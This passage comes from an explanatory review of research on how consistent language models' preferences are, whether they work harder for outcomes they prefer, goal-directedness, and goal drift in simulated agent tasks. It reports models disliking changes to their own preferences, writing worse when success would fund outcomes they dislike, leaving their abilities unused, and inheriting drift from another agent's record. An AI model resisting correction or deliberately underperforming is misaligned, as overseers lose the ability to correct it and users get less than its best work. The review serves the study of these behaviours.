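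On the questions, cycles were rarer in more capable models. The logarithm of their frequency had a correlation of −0.67 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Excluding the six models with the strongest position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. The rank correlation, which depends less on extreme values, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43. With only 14 models left, a rank correlation of that size could easily have been due to chance.

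The result for professional tasks was less robust. With all the models included, the correlation between cycles and capability ranged from −0.41 to −0.63 across six alternative measures of capability, one of which was release date. When Wang and colleagues removed the seven models with strong position bias, the correlation with their main index was only −0.25. With the 13 remaining models, that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.35, so the filtered data neither confirm the trend nor rule it out.

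Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the choices. But the cause matters if we want to know whether capable models are more likely to have a stable ranking, because a model could lose its habit of choosing the first option without changing how it ranks the options. Models that reason before answering had much weaker position bias on average than the others, especially on the long task descriptions. Part of the trend could therefore come from reasoning, which many of the higher-scoring models did and most of the weaker ones did not.

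Release date is another possible explanation. On the questions, it correlated with the frequency of cycles at −0.69, about as strongly as the capability index did. Twenty models are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of newer training methods.

### Making one option better

A model might have few preference cycles among a fixed set of options and still respond strangely when one of them changes. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with "ladders", each containing seven versions of one outcome, with every version meant to be better than the one below it. The middle version of one ladder is "A human is happy for ten minutes." In the bottom version, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and in the top version, they feel happiness more intense than any they have known.

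The researchers compared each version with an unrelated outcome, such as saving one alligator from death. If more intense happiness is better, it should win against saving the alligator at least as often as milder happiness. They call a ladder strictly monotonic when its win rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows two possible sets of results, as wins in 20 trials.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
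|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Fails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The second model generally favours the better versions, but it fails because the fifth step wins one fewer comparison than the fourth. Ajayi and colleagues compared 100 ladders with 30 fixed outcomes each, giving 3,000 sequences per model. Across 16 configurations of different models, with reasoning on or off, an average of 59.5% of the sequences passed. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%.

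Ambiguous ladders do not explain most of these failures. The researchers kept only ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, could put in exactly the intended order. When the tested models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. So a model would usually choose more happiness over less, but might choose the smaller amount over the alligator more often than it chose the larger amount over the alligator. In one example from the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, the rate at which GLM-4.5 chose a ladder's steps over the alligator fell twice, between the third and fourth steps and between the sixth and seventh.

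The most useful comparison is within the GPT-5.4 family, which comes in three sizes. The table gives the share of sequences that passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and it helped the smallest model most. The mid-sized model beat the largest with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may make a small model more coherent than the larger one it learns from. They did not test this, and it does not readily explain why Nano did so badly without reasoning.

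Reasoning raised the scores of Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super by a few points but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with no reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly higher than the largest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning. These results are strong evidence against the idea that consistency simply increases with size, though three sizes of one model family are too few to establish a general pattern.

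Strict monotonicity has a weakness as a measure, because a sequence that never changes also passes. If a model would save the alligator whatever the person felt, all seven win rates would be zero, which is coherent but reveals little about how the model responds to better outcomes. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had notably flat curves, and with reasoning on, only 58.0% of its sequences had a statistically reliable upward trend. At all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning increased the share of sequences that passed but reduced the share with a reliable trend. Reasoning may therefore have raised the pass rate partly by making choices more lopsided, rather than by making the models better at weighing small improvements.

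Consistency also differed between topics. With reasoning on, an average of 89% of sequences passed when the ladder was about lives and species, but only 39% when it was about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the human writing they learnt from. This is plausible, but there were only four ladders about lives and species and three about personal freedom, so the wording of a few sentences could have produced much of the difference.

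### One noisy ranking or several

A single dip in a ladder could be an accident. To find out whether such inconsistencies are only noise, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. It should then choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices:

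P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C)).

If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. A is further above C than B is, so the same amount of noise should reverse the choice of A over C less often.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven models with freely available weights on four tasks, each with 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The models compared every pair of items in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

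Even a model with one stable ranking will sometimes violate the condition by chance. To estimate how often, the researchers ranked the items by their overall win rates and fitted a curve that used the gap between two items to predict the probability that the higher one would win. The curve could have any shape, as long as a larger gap never made the higher item less likely to win. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices from this curve and compared the violations with those in the real choices.

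On every task, each model violated the condition by more than its simulations did, even when the researchers kept the instructions and option order fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The average excess over the simulations ranged from about 0.02 percentage points for one model on city populations to about 9 for another on the Moral Machine, so a violation can be statistically clear but too small to matter much in practice.

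Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may have several rankings, each consistent in itself, and use different ones for different answers. Bales's example of a company board shows how this could produce a cycle. If a model used one of the three directors' rankings at random for each answer, it would choose plan X over Y two thirds of the time, and would choose Y over Z and Z over X equally often. They fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model with up to five rankings, each with its own weight and its own allowance for random answers. In most cases it predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, and the gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

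If a model had several preference rankings, its average preference could be a poor guide to any one answer. In people's answers to the Moral Machine, for example, researchers estimated that the main ranking, with a weight of 59%, favored protecting children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored protecting doctors and executives. An average of the two would describe neither group of respondents well. If a model contained both rankings, two users could ask it the same question and get answers based on different priorities.

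An agent with several rankings might contradict itself from one step of a task to the next, or it might settle on one ranking and follow it to the end. Asking separate questions cannot distinguish these cases, because the agent answers each one afresh. An agent that kept to one ranking throughout a task could look coherent to the user who assigned it but behave differently for the next user.

A model can produce several different rankings without having several sets of values. On city populations, two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's fitted rankings placed Denver third, and the main one placed it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest American city, and the rankings reflect confusion about that fact. A model's beliefs about what a policy would achieve might be similarly unstable, leading it to choose inconsistently between policies while always preferring the same result.

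Several rankings may not explain all the violations. On the Moral Machine, the fitted model for the larger and newer Gemma 4 31B had just one ranking, yet Gemma's choices violated the condition by more than the simulated choices did. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise might be correlated across comparisons, and that their method cannot distinguish this from multiple rankings. A language model might also choose by age in one comparison and by occupation in another.

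Their test also assumes that the noise is the same for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues allowed each outcome its own spread. If we add a pet parrot with an average score of 2 and a spread of 4 to the earlier example, the parrot beats the kayak about 60% of the time, and the kayak beats the mug 76% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires the parrot to beat the mug at least 76% of the time, but the Thurstone formula gives only 69%. The model's choices violate the condition even though they contain no cycle and the average scores give a single ranking of parrot, kayak, mug. The study is therefore strong evidence against a single ranking if the noise is equal, but much weaker evidence if the noise varies between items.

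The study finds no clear relation between capability and the number of rankings. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 3 12B needed about two rankings and Gemma 4 31B needed one. On jokes, Gemma 3 12B needed one and Gemma 4 31B needed about three.

### Why the findings can all be true

Suppose a model always chooses strong happiness over mild happiness. It chooses mild happiness over saving the alligator 70% of the time, and strong happiness over saving the alligator 65% of the time. These choices contain no cycle, and ranking strong happiness first, mild happiness second and saving the alligator third predicts the majority choice in all three pairs. The model therefore does well on the measures that Mazeika and colleagues used. But it chooses happiness over saving the alligator less often when the happiness is stronger, so it fails strict monotonicity and violates strong stochastic transitivity.

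This is why about 40% of ladders can fail even though fewer than 1% of sets of three are cycles. A ladder also has six steps, and a dip at any of them makes it fail. If dips were independent and equally likely at each step, a dip at only about 8% of steps would produce a 40% failure rate. Neighbouring steps are also similar by design, so a small shift in the model's answers can reverse their order. Most random pairs of outcomes, such as an asteroid impact and a kayak, are easier to rank.

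A model can pass all these tests and still be inconsistent about amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate what a described customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the customer indifferent between two. Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay $300 for one flight and $260 for another, and the tickets cost $200 and $180. The customer gains $100 from the first and $80 from the second, so the second would have to be $20 cheaper to match the first. If the model answers $50, it has ranked the flights consistently but contradicted itself about the size of the difference. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements of this kind, which persisted when they averaged repeated answers. The models were judging someone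 else's preferences, so the results are not direct evidence of what the models themselves favour, but they suggest that a ranking that predicts choices well may be unreliable for calculating trade-offs.

Higher-scoring models form fewer preference cycles and fit a single ranking better, although position bias, reasoning and newer training methods may account for part of this. This is the least demanding kind of consistency, and the evidence on capability is strongest for it. Researchers have not shown that greater capability makes models respond more consistently to small improvements or keep to one ranking across separate questions.

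### A ranking of many things

Even perfect consistency on these tests would not make a model single-minded. A ranking of 500 outcomes includes money, animals, human welfare and tax policy, and a model with a place for each of them can trade one against another. Mazeika and colleagues examined such trade-offs by varying quantities. For a good *X*, they found that

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

often described the value of *N* units very well. Under this formula, going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much value as going from 10 to 100. An agent with such preferences over several goods would usually spread its resources, like the agent that bought both paperclips and staples.

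The trade-offs can still be objectionable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries above lives in others, although it might deny this if asked directly.

The preferences Wang and colleagues found were also varied. Models favoured questions that asked them to explain a concept and avoided obscene questions and those where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Given a choice between shorter and longer versions of the same task, they were more inclined to choose the shorter one for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. Such a preference may conflict with the goal a user assigns, though whether it reduces a model's effort is a separate question.

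Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether capability was related to openness to correction. They added outcomes in which the model's own preferences had been reversed, and measured how strongly it disliked the larger reversals. More capable models disliked them more, with a correlation of −0.64 between MMLU results and the researchers' score for accepting change. The models were judging hypothetical outcomes, and nobody with authority had told them to change. The researchers say the result does not indicate active resistance by current models.

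Changing a model's preferences through training was fairly easy in the one case tested. Training Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the smaller models, so this result does not establish that larger ones, which expressed more dislike of such changes, would be as easy to retrain.

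## Do language models put their abilities to work for a goal?

A language model can rank hundreds of outcomes consistently without trying to bring about any of them. It has learnt from human writing which outcomes people consider better, and its rankings may simply reflect this. An agent that has an outcome as its goal should also choose actions that make the outcome more likely, and work harder when the outcome depends on its work. Consistent rankings are therefore weak evidence of a goal unless the same preferences also affect what the model does.

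### Preferred outcomes as prizes

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted a preference ranking for each of seven models in each of four domains: religions, animal species, countries and policies. In the first three domains, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas. The 28 rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the least accurate predicted 88.9%.

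The next step required tasks on which extra effort makes a visible difference. According to *Do LLMs have desires*, a forum post about the experiment, strongly urging models to try harder did not raise their scores on standard science, mathematics and programming tests, apparently because they already do their best on these. Zhou and Ackerman therefore chose four writing tasks: persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

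Each model wrote two versions of the same piece for an imaginary competition. For one version, the model was told that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and for the other, an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces without seeing these promises, and the majority vote decided the winner. If preferences worked as incentives, the piece written for the preferred outcome should have won clearly more than half the time.

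It won 51.2% of the non-tied comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Other changes to the prompt had much larger effects.

| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Win rate of the changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as the prize | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
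| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome as the prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The effort instruction improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. Some of that improvement may be due to length, because the instruction made the failure reports about 66 words longer on average and the judges tended to favour longer reports. Preferred prizes hardly changed any piece's length.

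Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the prizes were too small to matter. Models did not reliably win more often when the gap between the two outcomes' scores was larger, and they did no better with 1,000 lives at stake than with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

The harmful prizes included research into biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Models wrote worse when success would fund a harmful prize, even after the researchers had removed the refusals. A promised consequence can affect a model's work if it is bad enough. The main experiment hints at the same effect. Where the gap between the two outcomes was widest, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time, which the forum post attributes to poor work for policies the models disliked. The models may hold back for outcomes they have learnt to avoid, without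 working harder for those they favour.

### What the missing effect can show

One reader of the forum post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful prizes in the same competition did change the models' behaviour, and that the models seldom expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This makes it unlikely that the models ignored the prize, but it is weaker evidence that they believed the prize was real. Developers train models to avoid helping with weapons even when a request might be fictional, so a model could think every prize was fake and still write badly for a sponsor of biological weapons.

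Even if the models believed in the prizes, the result would not show that they have no preferences. A translator who supports one charity and dislikes another may translate equally well for both, because she holds all her work to the same professional standard. Developers similarly train models to give good answers regardless of who benefits. A model trained this way could have preferences and still ignore them when writing a grant abstract, as most users would want it to.

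The experiment makes it unlikely that the preferences these models show in forced choices noticeably improve their writing on such tasks. It does not show whether those preferences affect which action a model chooses. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the newest frontier models, which might respond differently.

There is better evidence that preferences affect choices. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had five frontier models rank 72 possible donation recipients (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026). When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice closely followed their rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low. But this advice is very close to a stated preference, since the model again picks one of two names.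 The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to express their own views.

Slama and colleagues found much less of an effect when they looked at the quality of work. They told the models that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks with tools, they found no effect in any model.

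Stated preferences can also be a poor guide to choices when the setting changes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to preference questions to predict their behaviour in the final round of several games, where there are no later rounds to plan for. The mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour was most consistent for the money the model itself would receive, but for the partner's money and environmental outcomes it depended on the game and the model.

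### Measuring the use of ability

A model that does not work harder for its own preferences may still work hard for a goal that a user assigns. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". An agent that does its best and fails is fully goal-directed by this definition. One that could do better with the abilities it has is not. Their measure is

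GD = (actual − random) / (predicted − random),

where "actual" is the agent's average score, "random" is the average score from acting at random, and "predicted" is what the agent would score if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means no better than chance.

In their simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. A single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, and averaging four readings halves the error. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower by adding errors of this kind to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seem tallest. The predicted score is the average height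 of these simulated towers.

Suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm high. The possible towers are 18, 16 and 14 cm high, so random choices average 16 cm. Two models might then score as follows.

| Model | Predicted height | Actual height | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.8 cm | 17.2 cm | 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 |
| B | 17.0 cm | 17.0 cm | 1.0 / 1.0 = 1 |

Model A builds taller towers than Model B and is better at measuring, but it measures less carefully than it could. Model B uses all the skill it has.

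The other tasks were harder. In one, the model knew the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced about a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. In the last task, the model had to do all of this without being told the heights.

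### Which models used their abilities

Everitt and colleagues tested the goal-directedness of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even the top two seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring, though the gap was small enough to be chance. Both scored very highly on building two equal towers, but neither was perfect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could carry out a given building plan almost without error, but they did no better than other models when they also had to make the plan, so their goal-directedness was lower.

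The clearest sign of unused ability was that every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the only task. On the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and went ahead without them, which made its towers worse.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer did not matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of its predicted score. Like Zhou and Ackerman's effort instruction, this shows that models do not always work as well as they can, and that a few words can change how well they work.

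A poor score on a composite task might have other causes. Because models often do worse as a conversation gets longer, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the separate steps within one long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the composite task, so length does not fully explain the gap. Models might also fail to see how the steps fit together. Judging from the logs, they nearly always had the right approach, though on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best one.

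Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring for this reason would score low on goal-directedness because it gives weight to something besides the tower, which makes it less single-minded about the assigned goal.

Later work on agents has found similar gaps without applying this measure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, concludes that skill at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success on the whole task. Agents that make most of their tool calls correctly still often fail. But this could happen even if they use all their ability. If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the task only about 36% of the time. Only a lower success rate would suggest unused ability, which is why Everitt and colleagues compare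 actual performance with a prediction from the sub-skills.

### Looking inside the model

A mistaken picture of the situation can also make an agent look less goal-directed than it is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such mistakes from a lack of goal-directedness by examining a model's behaviour and internal activity together. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion parameters, a complete text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

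The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids, which were seven squares across, to 78.7% on the largest, which were 15 squares across. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model seemed to be responding to the task itself and not to the layout of particular grids.

GPT-OSS-20B always fetched the key first when a locked door blocked its way. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. It had earned no rewards in these grids, unlike the key-collecting agents that Koch and colleagues trained. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learnt from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with the assigned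 goal.

To see how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the content of each square from the model's internal activations. The probe identified roughly 70 to 75% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, within two steps of their true positions. They then compared the model's moves with this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the mistakes came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

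This is plausible, but the evidence is modest. The model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, with about 87% of them optimal on the real grid. A mistaken move can also fit the decoded grid by luck, because on open ground two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. In the densest mazes, where lucky matches are less likely, only 37.4% of the mistakes fitted the decoded grid.

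The probe's accuracy also fell to about 60% after the model had reasoned about its move, while the next move became easier to predict from the activations. Altering the activations directly changed the model's moves only when every layer was altered at once. The researchers had found information about the grid inside the model, but had not shown that the model used it in the form the probe detected.

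Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence from a different task in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B a list of small programming steps, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They then studied the model's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text, to find the ones that carry the next step. From the output of 122 such heads, they could describe the step correctly about 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write it. When they redirected a broader set of 250 heads to the instructions for a different task, the model carried out the next step of that task about 94% of the time, even in another programming language.

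The network appears to reread the instructions repeatedly, compare them with the code written so far, and work out what remains, rather than carry the goal forward from token to token. Whether this counts as having a goal depends on the definition. Some accounts require a single state that lasts until the goal is achieved, while others require only that the system represent the goal whenever the goal causes its behaviour. In either case, changing what the model reads changes what it pursues, so this kind of assigned goal is easy to replace. The experiment did not test a goal that conflicts with habits from training.

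### Better performance or fuller use of ability

Everitt and colleagues found only a weak relation between capability and goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across the four tasks, which suggests that the property is fairly stable in each model. But this order did not closely match their skill at the separate steps. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate trend, and the two highest scorers were among the newest, so differences in training could explain their lead. Arghal and colleagues tested a single model, so their results cannot show a trend.

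Rising performance does not settle the question either, because a more able model has more ability it can leave unused. Suppose model B from the earlier example gets better at measuring, so that its predicted height rises from 17.0 to 17.8 cm, but its actual height rises only from 17.0 to 17.5 cm. It now builds taller towers, but its goal-directedness has fallen from 1 to 0.83.

Newer reinforcement learning that rewards a finished task might well close this gap, because it would penalise a model for skipping a measurement and building the wrong tower. To test this, researchers would need to measure the same model's goal-directedness before and after such training. Everitt and colleagues could not include reasoning models, because these often made up the environment's replies. The evidence that more capable models perform better is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they use more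 of their ability.

Even a high score would not show that a model is single-minded or resists correction, because the block tasks include nothing else of value for the model to protect and nobody tells it to stop.

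## Do more capable agents keep to an assigned goal, and drop it when told to?

Newer language models usually keep to an assigned goal better than older ones when people in the task argue against it. In the main study, the two most persistent models also changed course reliably when their instructions changed, so persistence doesn't necessarily make an agent harder to correct. But two other models that were just as steady under pressure kept pursuing the old goal after the change. Some models also took up the wrong goal after reading a record of another agent pursuing it.

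### A fund manager under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures it by having language models manage a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, gives the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each step, which represents one quarter, the agent receives a budget, looks up stocks, and buys or sells. Some stocks serve the assigned goal and the rest serve a competing one, such as maximising profit, so the agent cannot spend the same money on both goals.

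The agent then comes under pressure from news about rivals with better returns, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions from colleagues. If it begins to drift from its goal, it also reads articles that praise the new strategy. No message tells the agent to change its goal, so ignoring them all would show that it is persistent, but not that it resists correction.

The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one in which nobody disturbed the agent. An agent that put 90% of its budget into suitable stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure had a drift of 0.3. They tested two larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and a smaller one from each family, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

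All four models drifted from their goal when the system prompt simply stated it. Their drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. When the goal was to make profits, the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6 and the two larger ones above 0.9, so the more capable models were less persistent. A firmer prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal, removed nearly all the drift and had a larger relative effect on the more capable models.

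One explanation is that the larger models were better at working out what the firm probably wanted. A manager told only to maximise profits might reasonably listen when the firm's own stakeholders object to how those profits are made, and the firmer prompt rules that interpretation out. Training may also have contributed, since Arike and colleagues found that blunt demands were less effective than appeals to helpfulness or honesty, such as an email explaining how higher returns would help pension funds.

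### Returning to the original goal

In a harder test, the agent first had to maximise profits until the firm managed $5 billion, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. No one told the agent when the firm reached that threshold, so it had to keep checking. Even with the firmer prompt, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and drift increased with the length of the first phase.

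GPT-4o-mini was already drifting after a first phase of 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens). In 240 runs it never drifted in what it bought, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell what it already had. In both families, the larger model drifted less. Comparing models within a family gives better evidence about capability than comparing across developers, but this result comes from only two pairs of models.

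Agents generally stopped buying the wrong stocks more reliably than they sold the ones they already had. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely in line with the restored goal, but the longer the first phase lasted, the more of its old portfolio it kept.

Arike and colleagues investigated why long first phases caused drift. They replaced the whole phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these replies the record contained, the more the agents failed to return to their task, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do worst. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers treat them as suggestive.

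The results fit the idea that agents tend to copy what the record shows them doing. This would also explain why pressure alone caused so little drift under the firm prompt. An agent that starts by buying the right stocks can resist fifty angry emails just by repeating itself, but when the task requires a change, the same habit makes it look as if it has forgotten its goal.

### Newer models and inherited drift

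Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using an even more explicit prompt and a score based on what the agent holds at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*) / *T*,

where *A* is the amount invested in line with the goal, *M* is the amount invested against it and *T* is the total budget. If an agent has 80 of its 100 invested in line with the goal and the other 20 invested against it, its drift is

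0.5 − 0.5 × (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.2.

If the other 20 were in cash, the drift would be 0.1. The score depends only on current holdings, so an agent that drifts can still bring it back to zero.

The agents' assigned goal was profit, but they were under pressure to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely did. In one run, GPT-4o-mini noted which stock had the highest expected growth, mentioned the criticism the firm was facing, and bought a different stock associated with cleaner technology. In the same situation, Qwen3-235B acknowledged the criticism and kept looking for growth. GPT-4o-mini was the only older model in the comparison and is also small, so its size, age or training could explain the difference.

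Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the record of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had it continue for 10 more steps. The system prompt still gave profit as the only goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same kind of pressure when they started afresh, continued the drift and generally increased it. Qwen3-235B wrote about the firm's commitment to sustainability. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the correct goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

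Results for the same model varied considerably between runs, and all the runs continued the same record, so the exact ranking of models may not mean much. The finding that a model can resist pressure and still inherit drift is more reliable, since it appeared in more than one model family. It matters because developers increasingly have several agents work on one long task, and a strong agent may take over from a weaker one.

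The researchers also tested the newer models with a temporary goal, putting low emissions first and profit afterwards. Most switched goals when the 32-step first phase ended and drifted little after that. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse, and reasoning did not solve the problem for Claude. When the models took over from GPT-4o-mini 10 steps after it should have switched goals, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning also did so when the first phase was shortened to 16 steps.

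The other models mostly spent new money correctly but failed to sell old stocks. Suppose an agent inherits 100 in low-emission stocks and puts 10 a quarter into high-growth ones. After ten quarters, if prices stay the same, it has 100 in each group and a drift of 0.5, although every purchase was right. In one run, Qwen3-235B named two low-growth stocks as prime candidates for sale but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use its whole budget, including existing investments. But an agent that states the right goal and spends all its new money on it has hardly abandoned it. Its failure is closer to one that Everitt and colleagues found, in which models didn't use an ability they had and skipped measurements they knew they should take.

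### Wording, reasoning and an emergency room

Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover test without the sentence that told agents to include their existing investments. GPT-5-mini, which had followed the fuller prompt perfectly, struggled without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally better, and the other models did about the same or slightly worse. Adding one sentence to a prompt could therefore make a model look much more persistent.

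To see whether the results held outside finance, the researchers had agents manage a hospital emergency room queue. The assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill each patient was. The pressure came from complaints, threats of bad publicity and reports of deaths. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, so almost half would die within three steps of waiting.

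Drift here is the share of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient that are in the wrong order in the queue. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs. If one uninsured patient is first in the queue and the other is last, two of the four pairs are in the wrong order, so the drift is 0.5.

Most of the newer models kept insured patients first for all 45 steps. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, they also recovered better than they had in the stock-trading task, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after inheriting a record of drift under pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than trading, with fewer tools and possible actions. They ran each experiment with only five random seeds, so small differences between models are not very informative.

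A low drift score is not obviously good in this setting. An agent that moves a dying patient forward has departed from its instructions, but it may remember them perfectly and give some weight to the patient's life. It gets the same score as an agent that makes the same move because it has lost track of its task. The stock-market prompt has a similar effect, because it includes an instruction to ignore emissions completely. Both tests therefore measure persistence in a *single-minded* goal, and an agent can do badly by being less single-minded than instructed.

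Reasoning made agents more likely to recognise the correct goal after a takeover. Under pressure in the emergency room setting, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted from its assigned goal when it used reasoning and mostly kept to it otherwise. Perhaps reasoning gave the model more opportunity to consider the patients, but five seeds are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### When the instructions change

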